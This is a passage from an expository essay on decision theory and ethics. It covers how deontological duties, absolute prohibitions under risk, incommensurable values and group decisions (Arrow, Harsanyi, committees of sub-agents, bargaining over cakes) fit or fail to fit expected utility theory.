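The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. Portmore's reason is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, so Vera should prefer two lies by others to one of her own, although a bystander has no reason to share that preference. Her ranking may also have to depend on the date. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that duties of this kind forbid a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. The table gives the utility of lying today, followed by the utility of refusing.

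| Utility function | A lie today prevents two by others | A lie today prevents five of her own tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for every lie | −1 / −2, so she lies | −1 / −5, so she lies |
| −10 for each of her own lies, −1 for any other | −10 / −2, so she refuses | −10 / −50, so she lies |
| −10 for each lie she tells today, −1 for any other | −10 / −2, so she refuses | −10 / −5, so she refuses |

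Only the last function fits her duty in both cases. It is an ordinary utility function under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the theorem is about one person's preferences at one time, and the demand for a ranking that everyone shares comes from ethics.

But Vera's ranking now changes every night. Suppose she will have to tell two lies on Wednesday unless she tells one on Tuesday. On Monday she scores the single lie at −1 and the two lies at −2, so she pays £1 to arrange the single lie. On Tuesday she scores the single lie at −10 and the two lies at −2, so she pays £1 to cancel the arrangement. If she doesn't foresee this change, she ends up with the same two lies and £2 less. As with Nora's dated payments, the theorem gives her a utility function for each day but not one for the whole week.

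### Moral views that resist the method

Dreier and others hold that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible situation. Brown argues that some familiar theories don't. He describes a theory by the options it permits in each situation, and proves that it amounts to maximizing a single complete and transitive ranking of outcomes exactly when it meets three conditions:

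- Agent neutrality: it permits the same options whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: it always permits at least one option.
- Dominance: if it permits x and forbids y in one situation, it never permits y when x is available.

Vera's duty not to lie violates agent neutrality. Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking, but objects that we could then combine the rankings in many ways, because nothing determines how an outcome for Vera compares with an outcome for Tom. There would be no single "good" that everyone ought to maximize. This matters for a theory of the good, but it doesn't show that Vera has no utility function, since hers needn't be comparable with anyone else's.

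The other two conditions also constrain a single person. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise, and has promised to be in two places at noon, has no permissible option. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options always puts at least one at the top, so it can't represent her view that every option is wrong.

Dominance fails for satisficers, who accept any option that is good enough. In Brown's example, a theory permits any option that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the theory permits 100 and forbids 80. If we replace 120 with 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and the theory permits both 100 and 80. The first verdict requires 100 to rank above 80, while the second requires them to rank equally.

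A ranking with gaps would fit these verdicts. Someone could prefer one option to another only when the second produces less than 80% as much well-being as the first, and choose any option unless she prefers an alternative to it. But Brown shows that more than one such ranking fits, because the verdicts don't always distinguish equally good options from options she can't compare.

### Is the rewritten duty still a duty?

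Many philosophers think consequentializing misrepresents a duty even when it gives the right verdicts. Portmore traces the objection back to W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt, who held that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. The consequentialized theory reverses this, making the act wrong because its outcome ranks low. Christopher Howard gives the example of a mafia that will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is the value of the person you would be killing, but in the consequentialized theory your reason seems to be a self-indulgent preference not to be a killer yourself. Portmore replies that this preference may rest on the respect you owe that person.

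The dispute matters less to a decision theorist, because a utility function isn't meant to give Vera's reasons for refusing to lie. Seth Lazar, whom Portmore quotes, calls his interest in consequentializing "purely instrumental". He uses it to apply decision theory to duties when the facts are uncertain.

A more serious problem for that purpose is where the ranking comes from. We could ask which acts Vera thinks permissible and rank their outcomes above those of the acts she thinks wrong. If this produces a ranking at all, it is bound to match her verdicts, but it is as uninformative as the utility function for the robot that twitched left, right, right. Portmore prefers to start with separate judgments about which outcomes a person ought to prefer, then adjust these and the moral verdicts until they fit together. But the preferences and verdicts may conflict. A moral theory may require a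 father to turn his daughter in to the police, although it seems that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. Anyone using this method then has to revise one of these judgments, so the final theory may not contain the duty they started with.

### Duties that outweigh everything else

The penalty of 10 stops Vera from lying to prevent two lies by others, but it doesn't stop her from lying to prevent eleven. If each of their lies counts equally and she thinks that preventing any number of them could never justify one of her own, no finite penalty is large enough.

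Killing raises the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose Vera thinks that no benefit could justify killing an innocent person, and she therefore refuses to take any risk of doing so, however small. Let doing nothing have a utility of 0, some benefit a utility of 1, and killing someone a utility of −W. An act that kills with probability q, and otherwise produces the benefit, has an expected utility of

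(1 − q) × 1 − qW, which is positive when q < 1/(1 + W).

If W is a billion, Vera should accept any risk smaller than about one in a billion. A larger W makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero. Since Vera accepts no risk, no real number for W fits her preferences. They violate continuity, because she prefers the benefit to doing nothing and doing nothing to killing, but no gamble between the benefit and killing is exactly as good to her as doing nothing.

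Making W infinite doesn't solve the problem, although *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (S. A. Schroeder, 2017) describes an absolute ban on lying in roughly this way, with each person assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. If killing has a utility of −∞, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing has an expected utility of −∞ too, and Vera would have to be indifferent between that chance and certain killing. Tarsney adds that if fulfilling an absolute duty is worth +∞, and every option has some chance of fulfilling one and some chance of violating one, then every option's expected utility is undefined.

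The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out a better representation in 1954. It gives each outcome a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single number. To compare two lotteries, we take the expected value of each number in the list and look at the first. We look at the second only if the first is tied, and so on. For Vera, the first number could be minus the number of innocent people she kills, and the second the number she helps:

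| Option | Expected vector |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | (0, 0) |
| Help 100 people, with a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone | (−0.000001, 100) |
| Kill one person to help 1,000 | (−1, 1,000) |

She prefers each option to the one below it, so she distinguishes a tiny risk of killing from a certainty of it. Philosophers say that avoiding killing has lexical priority for her, because the comparison works like alphabetical order. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) shows that vectors ordered this way can represent a transitive ordering of any alternatives, not only lotteries.

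Vera's preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies both vectors by the same positive number and then adds the same vector to each. This preserves the order of the first numbers, including ties, and the order of the second numbers, so her preference between the lotteries doesn't change. Hausner also proved the converse: any preferences over lotteries that satisfy these three axioms have a representation of this kind, though the vectors may need more than two numbers. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a more direct derivation. So Vera has no utility function in the usual sense, but the money pumps for cycles and for reversals inside mixtures don't work on her.

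In practice, almost everything she might do carries some risk of killing someone, so the first numbers are rarely tied and the people she could help rarely affect her choice. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises the same problem for Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If even a tiny chance of a new masterpiece has priority over lesser goods, it seems that all charitable donations should go to the arts and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

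### How much risk does an absolute duty allow?

Vera could instead hold that her duty applies only when an act is certain to kill. But almost nothing is certain, so the duty would almost never apply. A compromise is to set a threshold. Her duty might forbid any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, whatever the benefits, but allow smaller risks if the benefits are large enough.

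Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for thresholds, which Tarsney retells. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him. You ought to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but you must never kill someone who is endangering them unknowingly. Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. Each shot is below the threshold, so you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

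1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

so you may not shoot both.

One reply is that the risks add up, so shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal justice in any large society. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%, a thousandth of the threshold used here. A million convictions could still include about 50 innocent people, and would almost certainly include at least one. If each juror has to count only the risks she has taken herself, the standard of proof will depend on the jurors' previous trials.

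*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies that the threshold view avoids the paradox if the duty rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both. That is a sensible answer about the skiers, but Huemer argues that a simple version of the view permits much worse acts. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a soldier has two ways to end a war and save many times more lives than he takes. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it. The view forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant's chance of being killed is only 10%.

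Tarsney himself replies that an absolute duty applies to one choice at a time. You may shoot both skiers because you may shoot each, and the pair of shots has no further moral status. But suppose the only way to stop either skier is to hit both with a single bullet. Then you have only one choice, with a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, so you have to let twenty people die. If you could also shoot the skiers separately, you would be allowed to fire the same bullet. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks every other way of keeping absolute duties is at least as bad.

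Thresholds also seem arbitrary, since it is hard to say why 5% should be acceptable and 6% not. Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you would rather go to a big match. If breaking a promise is worse than anything else, and keeping one is better than anything else, then painting stochastically dominates the match if and only if the chance that you promised is at least 50%. This gives a principled minimum, but a very lax one. As Tarsney notes, a judge should worry about punishing the innocent even at a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent.

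Thresholds have another drawback. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes absolute prohibitions as a safeguard for AI systems. He handles risk by rounding an act's expected violations of duty, so that small ones become zero. He illustrates the result with an example in which Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
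|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie doesn't | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, and enough other lives are at stake, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, he would have to refuse, because he would certainly kill Amber. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten her by pulling the trigger. So he ought to pull it only while he doesn't know which chamber is loaded. This violates the sure-thing principle and independence, which Hausner's vectors satisfy.

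Barrington argues that money pumps needn't worry someone like Ronnie, because he doesn't judge his acts only by how valuable their outcomes are. This argument works when the "loss" is a refusal to violate a duty. But Ronnie can also lose money much as Omar did, by paying a cent to have a machine pull the trigger at noon and another to switch it off once he learns whether chamber 1 is loaded. If he had kept his money, he would still have avoided killing or frightening Amber, so his duty doesn't explain why he should be content to have spent it.

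### Can an absolute duty fit a utility function?

Huemer's solution is to stop treating duties as absolute. If being certain to kill someone gives you a reason of weight W against an act, a probability p of killing them gives you a reason of weight p × W. Suppose killing an innocent skier is as bad as 100 other deaths. A 4% risk of killing one then counts as 4 deaths, so you may take it to save ten people. Shooting both skiers counts as 8 deaths and saves twenty people, so you may do that too. The theorem easily covers these values, but they imply that you should kill one innocent person to save 101 others.

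Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, describes a way to avoid that implication. When benefits compete with a duty, their total value can approach a limit that is lower than the weight of the duty. For example, let saving n people have a utility of n/(n + 1), and let each innocent person you kill subtract 20. The benefits can never reach 1, so no number of lives could justify certain killing, or even a 5% risk of it. Smaller risks can still be worth taking:

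| Skiers you shoot | People you save | Innocent people you expect to kill | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 0.04 | 10/11 − 0.8 ≈ 0.11 |
| Both | 20 | 0.08 | 20/21 − 1.6 ≈ −0.65 |

Since this is an ordinary utility function, these preferences satisfy all four axioms. An absolute duty is therefore compatible with the theorem if it is absolute only when killing is certain or the risk of it is large. Vera's refusal of every risk violates continuity, and Ronnie's rounding violates independence, so neither has a utility function.

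The function also avoids the paradox of the two skiers, because whether you should shoot one depends on whether you shoot the other. But it implies that you should shoot one skier and let the other ten people die, which would be hard to justify to those ten. Lee-Stronach defends limits of this kind by arguing, with Kant, that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. That could explain why benefits count for little when someone gets them by torturing a child, one of his examples. It doesn't obviously explain why the second ten people should count for so much less than the first ten. Huemer's objection about the courts also applies, since the function ranks any policy expected to kill more than 0.05 innocent people below doing nothing, however many people it saves.

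### Different values, with and without an exchange rate

Suppose Vera is offered a job abroad that would help her career but give her less time with her mother. The theorem can apply even though these two values are of different kinds. If some salary would make her indifferent between going and staying, she trades them off at some rate. The rate can vary, since an extra £10,000 may matter less to her if she is already well paid, and an extra visit may matter less if she already sees her mother every day. As long as her preferences satisfy the four axioms, one utility function represents them.

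When people call two values incommensurable, they often mean that no such rate exists. This could be true in two ways. In the first, Vera would refuse the job at any salary, and even a smaller risk to her time with her mother, whatever the pay. Time with her mother then has lexical priority. She can still rank every pair of options, and vectors represent her preferences.

Alternatively, Vera might stay if the job paid £5,000 more than her present one and go if it paid £60,000 more, but have no preference at £30,000 or at £31,000. This preferential gap violates completeness, so neither a utility function nor a vector represents her preferences exactly, though a set of utility functions with different exchange rates might. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a representation theorem that allows a person to have both lexical priorities and gaps.

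We can't distinguish these cases by asking Vera only about certainties. Many people say they wouldn't give up a close friend for any amount of money, but some of them would move to another city for a better job, knowing the friendship might not survive the distance. Both choices fit an ordinary utility function if the value of money has an upper limit, as the value of lives saved did in the skiers example. Someone whose friendships had lexical priority would also refuse the money, but would turn down the job unless moving was at least as safe for those friendships as staying.

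## Does a group of coherent agents have coherent preferences?

Vera's goals, duties and attachments all belong to one person, who can decide how to weigh them. In a group, every member may have settled her own values and the group may still have no consistent ranking. Take the family of three who could move to the coast, move to the city or stay put. Each of them has complete and transitive preferences:

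| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | coast | city | stay |
| Jonas | city | stay | coast |
| Mia | stay | coast | city |

They decide by majority vote. Hana and Mia prefer the coast to the city, Hana and Jonas prefer the city to staying, and Jonas and Mia prefer staying to the coast. The family's preferences therefore form a cycle, although nobody in the family has one:

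coast ≻ city ≻ stay ≻ coast.

This cycle can cost them money, as Nora's did. If each change of plan costs £100, three majority votes can return them to their original plan with £300 less. All three think this is worse than where they started, although each of them opposed one of the changes. Even without fees, the order of voting matters, because if they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option they leave until last always wins.

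Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem in general. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and doesn't make one member a dictator.

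Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. If the family members calibrate their utilities as Nora did, with 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst, they can add them up:

| | Coast | City | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mia | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Total if Mia counts double | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Each total gives a transitive ranking, but the two rankings are exact opposites. The family must first agree on how much each person counts, which the utilities don't determine.

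### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has to rank lotteries by a total of this kind if three assumptions hold:

1. Every member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

There are then fixed weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

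U(L) = w₁U₁(L) + … + wₙUₙ(L) + c,

where U is the group's utility function and U₁, …, Uₙ are the members'. The third assumption still allows some strange weights. For example, a family that wanted whatever Jonas didn't want could give him a negative one. To rule this out, we can also require the group to prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove the theorem using an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.9. Let G(apple, strawberry) be the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, with G(coconut, coconut) = 0 and G(banana, banana) = 1.

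1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so both are indifferent, and so is the group.
2. Since the group maximizes expected utility, the two tosses have the same expected utility for it: ½G(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½G(apple, coconut) + ½G(coconut, strawberry). Doubling both sides gives G(apple, strawberry) = G(apple, coconut) + G(coconut, strawberry).
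3. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, he is indifferent too. So G(apple, coconut) = 0.6 × G(banana, coconut). By the same reasoning, G(coconut, strawberry) = 0.9 × G(coconut, banana).
4. Therefore G(apple, strawberry) = 0.6 × G(banana, coconut) + 0.9 × G(coconut, banana). This is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, and the weights are the group's utilities for giving only Ann a banana and for giving only Bob one.

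Steps 2 and 3 rely on the second assumption, that the group already has a utility function. So the theorem describes coherent groups but doesn't show that coherent members will form one. The family that votes by majority violates the second assumption, even though it satisfies the first and also the third, since a vote in which nobody has a preference is a tie.

Harsanyi made the second assumption because he wanted to know how good a prospect is for society as a whole, and a moral judgment of this kind should plausibly satisfy the axioms. It is much less plausible that the decisions of a family or a parliament will satisfy them.

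The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. In 1953 Harsanyi had suggested setting them by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's tastes. If the observer satisfies the axioms, everyone gets the same weight. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe several difficulties. The observer has to compare being Ann, with Ann's tastes, to being Bob, with Bob's tastes, and may not be able to imagine either well enough. The observer also needs an attitude to risk, which is a matter of taste, so two impartial observers could disagree.

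A group could instead leave the weights unsettled. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* extends the theorem to members and groups with preferential gaps, representing the preferences of each by a set of utility functions. The group then has a set of weighting rules rather than a single one. For example, if the family accepts both equal weights and a double weight for Mia, it has no preference between any two of its three options.

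### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second assumption in 1967. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a drug that Ann and Bob need equally, and it is indifferent between giving the dose to Ann (A) and giving it to Bob (B). Many people would still rather toss a fair coin than simply give the dose to Ann, because the coin gives Bob a chance. Independence rules out this preference. If A ~ B, then mixing each of them equally with A must leave the clinic indifferent:

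½A + ½A ~ ½B + ½A.

The left side represents giving the dose to Ann for certain, and the right side represents tossing the coin. Under any utility function, the expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of its two possible results, so it can't be higher than both.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for society are bound by the rules of rational choice, and should if anything meet a higher standard than in private life. However the clinic decides, one patient will get the drug and the other won't, and the clinic regards the two results as equally good. Someone who accepts independence can still recommend flipping a coin for practical reasons, such as preventing favouritism.

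Valuing the toss for its own sake also raises a difficulty once the coin has landed. Suppose Ann wins. The clinic can now give her the dose or toss again, and it prefers to toss. If it ignores the first toss, it will keep tossing and never hand over the drug. If it takes the first toss into account, its choice depends on more than what is still possible, as Nora's did when she stuck to her plan.

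Alternatively, the clinic could count "Bob misses out after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Bob never had a chance". Its preferences then satisfy independence. Maurice did the same with cowardice, and Broome's rule allows it if caring about fairness is reasonable, which it surely is. But we could no longer work out the clinic's utility just from which patient gets the drug.

People who value equality also have to decide whether they want equal chances or equal results, and Mongin and Pivato report that these aims conflict. For example, both coin tosses in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem give Ann and Bob the same chances, but only the first ensures that they both get something they like or both get coconuts. A group that prefers the first toss for this reason violates the third assumption, because both members are indifferent between the tosses.

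Fairness can also make a group reverse a strict preference, as in an example from the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant. A couple must decide where to live. Ann prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob may get a job offer in California that he would love to accept. One rule that is sensitive to fairness multiplies the two partners' expected utilities, which favours options that leave neither of them with very little. Suppose their utilities are:

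| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

If California is out of the question, they choose Boston. But suppose there is an 80% chance of the job offer, and they have to decide in advance where to go if it doesn't come:

| Plan if there is no offer | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
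|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.213 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.184 |

Now they choose Atlanta, since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. This is the same kind of reversal as Omar's, so a trader might hope to sell them a switch to Boston once the offer falls through. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse to switch, because they still care that Bob had the better prospects when they made the plan. One reader objected that both would do better if Bob compensated Ann for moving to Boston. Garrabrant assumes no adequate compensation is possible for so large a decision.

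### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries with known probabilities, but in most real decisions a group's members also disagree about what is likely to happen. Suppose Ann and Bob own a café and are thinking of signing a long lease on a street that may get a tram stop. Ann wants a busy café and is 90% sure that the tram will come. Bob wants a quiet one and is 90% sure that it won't. Not signing has utility 0 for both.

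| | Tram | No tram | Expected utility of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | −30 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 |
| Bob | −30 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 |
| Total | −20 | −20 | −20 at any probability |

Both want to sign, but for incompatible reasons. If the partnership gives them equal weights, signing is a loss whether or not the tram comes, so no shared estimate of the probability could justify it. The partnership could justify signing only if it gave one partner more than three times the other's weight and adopted beliefs close to that partner's. If Ann's weight is five times Bob's, for example, the partnership should sign only if it thinks the tram is more than 87.5% likely to come.

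This conflict can't arise when members agree on the probabilities. If an act has positive expected utility for each of them under the same probabilities, any positively weighted sum of those utilities is positive too. When they disagree, the group has to choose between following its members' unanimous preference and evaluating the results with one set of beliefs and values. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato call the first standard ex ante and the second ex post, and explain that a group can accept both when the probabilities are known, but not in general. Mongin called agreement like Ann and Bob's "spurious unanimity", and it is doubtful that a group should follow it.

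Suppose a group derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its utilities only from their utilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if such a group also keeps any belief that all members share and never chooses an option when every member prefers another, then one member's preferences must always decide. Mongin later showed something similar for groups that satisfy Savage's axioms, without assuming that they combine beliefs and values separately. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, such a group can't follow every unanimous preference unless it copies one member.

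So a group that wants to be coherent may have to reject an option that all its members prefer. The members could avoid this by sharing their evidence until they agree on the probabilities, but the theorems don't guarantee that they will agree.

### Is a person a committee?

A committee can avoid money pumps without having a utility function if it gives every member a veto. The AI researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with pizza. One member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and they change their order only if neither objects. They will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But they won't exchange pepperoni for mushrooms, or the reverse. No series of exchanges can bring them back to the pizza they started with and less money, because each exchange leaves every member at least as well off.

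Such a committee has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushrooms, like Iris's gap between the egg and the album, and it responds by keeping whichever topping it already has. Conversely, any transitive preferences without cycles over finitely many options match those of some committee of this kind.

Wentworth argues that markets work in the same way. Suppose a market has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and someone offers it 25,000 more peppers for 10,000 of its mushrooms. Whether it accepts depends on who owns them. Ann cares more about peppers and ranks her holdings by the square of the number of peppers times the number of mushrooms. Bob cares more about mushrooms and ranks his by the number of peppers times the square of the number of mushrooms. If one of them owns nearly everything, then, counting in thousands:

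| Owner | Before the trade | After the trade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30² × 20 = 18,000 | 55² × 10 = 30,250 | accept |
| Bob | 30 × 20² = 12,000 | 55 × 10² = 5,500 | refuse |

An observer who sees only the totals can't find a utility function for the market, because the same totals can lead to different choices. The choices also depend on how wealth is distributed, which the observer doesn't see and which depends on past trades.

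People's choices also depend on their history. Wentworth therefore proposed that a person behaves approximately like a committee of utility-maximizing sub-agents, each with its own aims. One reader worried that if this description fits almost anyone, we learn little from it about how the mind works. Wentworth answered that having no cycles is a substantial constraint. He also conjectured that a brain that really contained sub-agents would be easier for evolution to improve, because small changes to it wouldn't introduce wasteful cycles. The mathematics doesn't support this hypothesis about brains, just as Iris's two utility functions didn't show that she contained two sub-agents.

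### Would the members give up their vetoes?

A group can avoid money pumps and still miss available gains. For example, a committee might receive two offers in turn. The first takes one pepper from Ann and gives Bob two mushrooms, and the second gives Ann three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Ann vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both and Ann had then given Bob a pepper, each would have ended up with one more pepper. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, used this example to argue that intelligent members would find a way to cooperate, so the group would come to act as a single agent. He conceded that their utility functions alone don't determine how they would share the gains, and that they would also need some idea of what is fair.

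Soares persuaded Wentworth, who then worked out a version of the argument with David Lorell. Their two pizza eaters use the names John and David:

| | Best | | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | sausage | pepperoni | mushroom | anchovy | cheese |
| David | sausage | anchovy | pepperoni | mushroom | cheese |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers to trade it for anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes that. They could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The group would then rank all five pizzas, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

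David might lose from this contract if offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. Suppose that 30% of evenings end with mushroom after John vetoes anchovy, and 60% end with anchovy after David vetoes pepperoni. John gives up his veto for good, while David tosses a coin once and gives his up only if it lands heads. On average, they gain anchovy on 30% of evenings and lose it on another 30%, so its expected share stays at 60%. The only overall effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni on 30% of evenings, a change they both like.

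Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group will tend to sign such contracts until a utility function represents its preferences. Their construction ranks the pizzas but not lotteries over them, so it would establish less than the four axioms even if it worked perfectly. They assume that the members agree about which offers are likely and that the contract is binding.

Like Petersen, Elliott Thornley objects that the argument assumes a short-sighted rule for trading. If John and David know that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, they can plan to accept both without a contract. If they don't know what is coming, they may miss the pepperoni, but they won't know they missed anything, so they have no reason to change.

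Wentworth replied that real agents are usually between these extremes, since they have some idea of future offers but no certainty. Thornley answered that such agents can treat accepting the anchovy as a lottery over what might follow. They may then lack a preference between that lottery and keeping what they have, in which case either choice is acceptable. This answer works better for groups that look ahead together than for a committee whose members veto one offer at a time. Such a committee would benefit from a contract if it could enforce one.

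A contract also has to benefit everyone who signs it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when this is possible in a model designed for neural networks. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both what it predicts and what it aims at. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They form a composite agent by raising each member's probabilities to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiplying the results together for each outcome, and rescaling them to add up to 100%. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

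Suppose two members have the same favourite outcome but disagree about the other two, and they have equal weights:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | First member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second member alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | |
| Composite | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |

The first member gains from joining the composite, and by symmetry the second does too. Both would lose if the composite averaged their probabilities. Lee and colleagues prove that a simple average can never benefit one member without harming another, and that the multiplying method can't either when there are only two outcomes. For some sets of members, no choice of weights lets them all gain.

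The composite's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, as in Harsanyi's formula. But the composite draws outcomes at random from its distribution, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would always choose outcome 1 if it could. Both members would like that even better, since it would give each an expected utility of −0.105. The theorems therefore show which mixtures of this kind benefit everyone, but not that a mixture is the best way for the members to combine.

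### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, one of the researchers behind that model, has also argued that a coalition shouldn't necessarily maximize expected utility at all. In an example from 2025, two agents care only about how much cake they get, and each values every extra cake equally. Suppose Ann and Bob have ten cakes, and Ann gets a of them. If they form a group that gives Ann a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, its utility is

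0.6a + 0.4(10 − a) = 4 + 0.2a,

which is highest when Ann gets all ten. If Bob's weight is larger, he gets everything. With equal weights the total is 5 however they divide the cakes, so the group is indifferent, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give them all to one person.

The members could toss a coin for the cakes, but an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its results, as in Diamond's example. Whoever loses the toss also has a strong reason to break the agreement. Ngo adds that the members would have to report their own utilities and could lie about them.

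Ngo therefore suggests that agents should bargain over a decision procedure and choose one under which each member does best by being honest. The simplest example is "I cut, you choose". If Ann divides the cakes and Bob picks a share, Ann does best to make the shares equal, and neither has to trust the other. Members could also vote, take charge of different kinds of decisions, or let one of them choose who decides. Ngo hopes to build a theory of agency on coalitions like these, but he describes the work as vague and tentative. He also acknowledges that such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own.

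One reader replied that Ngo's example underestimates how willing such agents are to gamble. Ann values an even chance of ten cakes as much as five cakes for certain, so she would accept the gamble at slightly better odds. Suppose she and Bob have £60 to spend on cakes. One of them will need cakes that cost £4 and the other will need cakes that cost £6, and each is equally likely to need the cheaper ones. If they split the money equally, one gets 7.5 cakes and the other gets 5, so each can expect 6.25. If they spend it all on whoever needs the cheaper cakes, that person gets 15 and the other gets none, so each can expect 7.5. Before they know who will need which cakes, both would agree to form a group that maximizes the total number of cakes, and that group is an expected-utility maximizer.

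The lopsided result also depends on the unusual assumption that each extra cake is worth at least as much to a person as the last. If each extra cake is worth less, a group with equal weights will divide the cakes. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes she gets, five each gives a total of about 4.47, while ten for one person gives only 3.16.

Another reader generalized the argument. If no member of a group can expect to do better without another doing worse, the group's plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The members may need to flip a coin, but only to choose between plans that tie for the highest sum.

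Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but thinks the deal easily breaks down among less ideal ones. Each member has a reason to lie about what her cakes cost. An ally of Ann's could sell cakes cheaply on the condition that only Ann eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her. If Bob learns that his cakes are the expensive ones, he can expect nothing more from the group, while his half of the money would buy him five cakes if he left. The group will keep maximizing total cake only if something prevents him from leaving.

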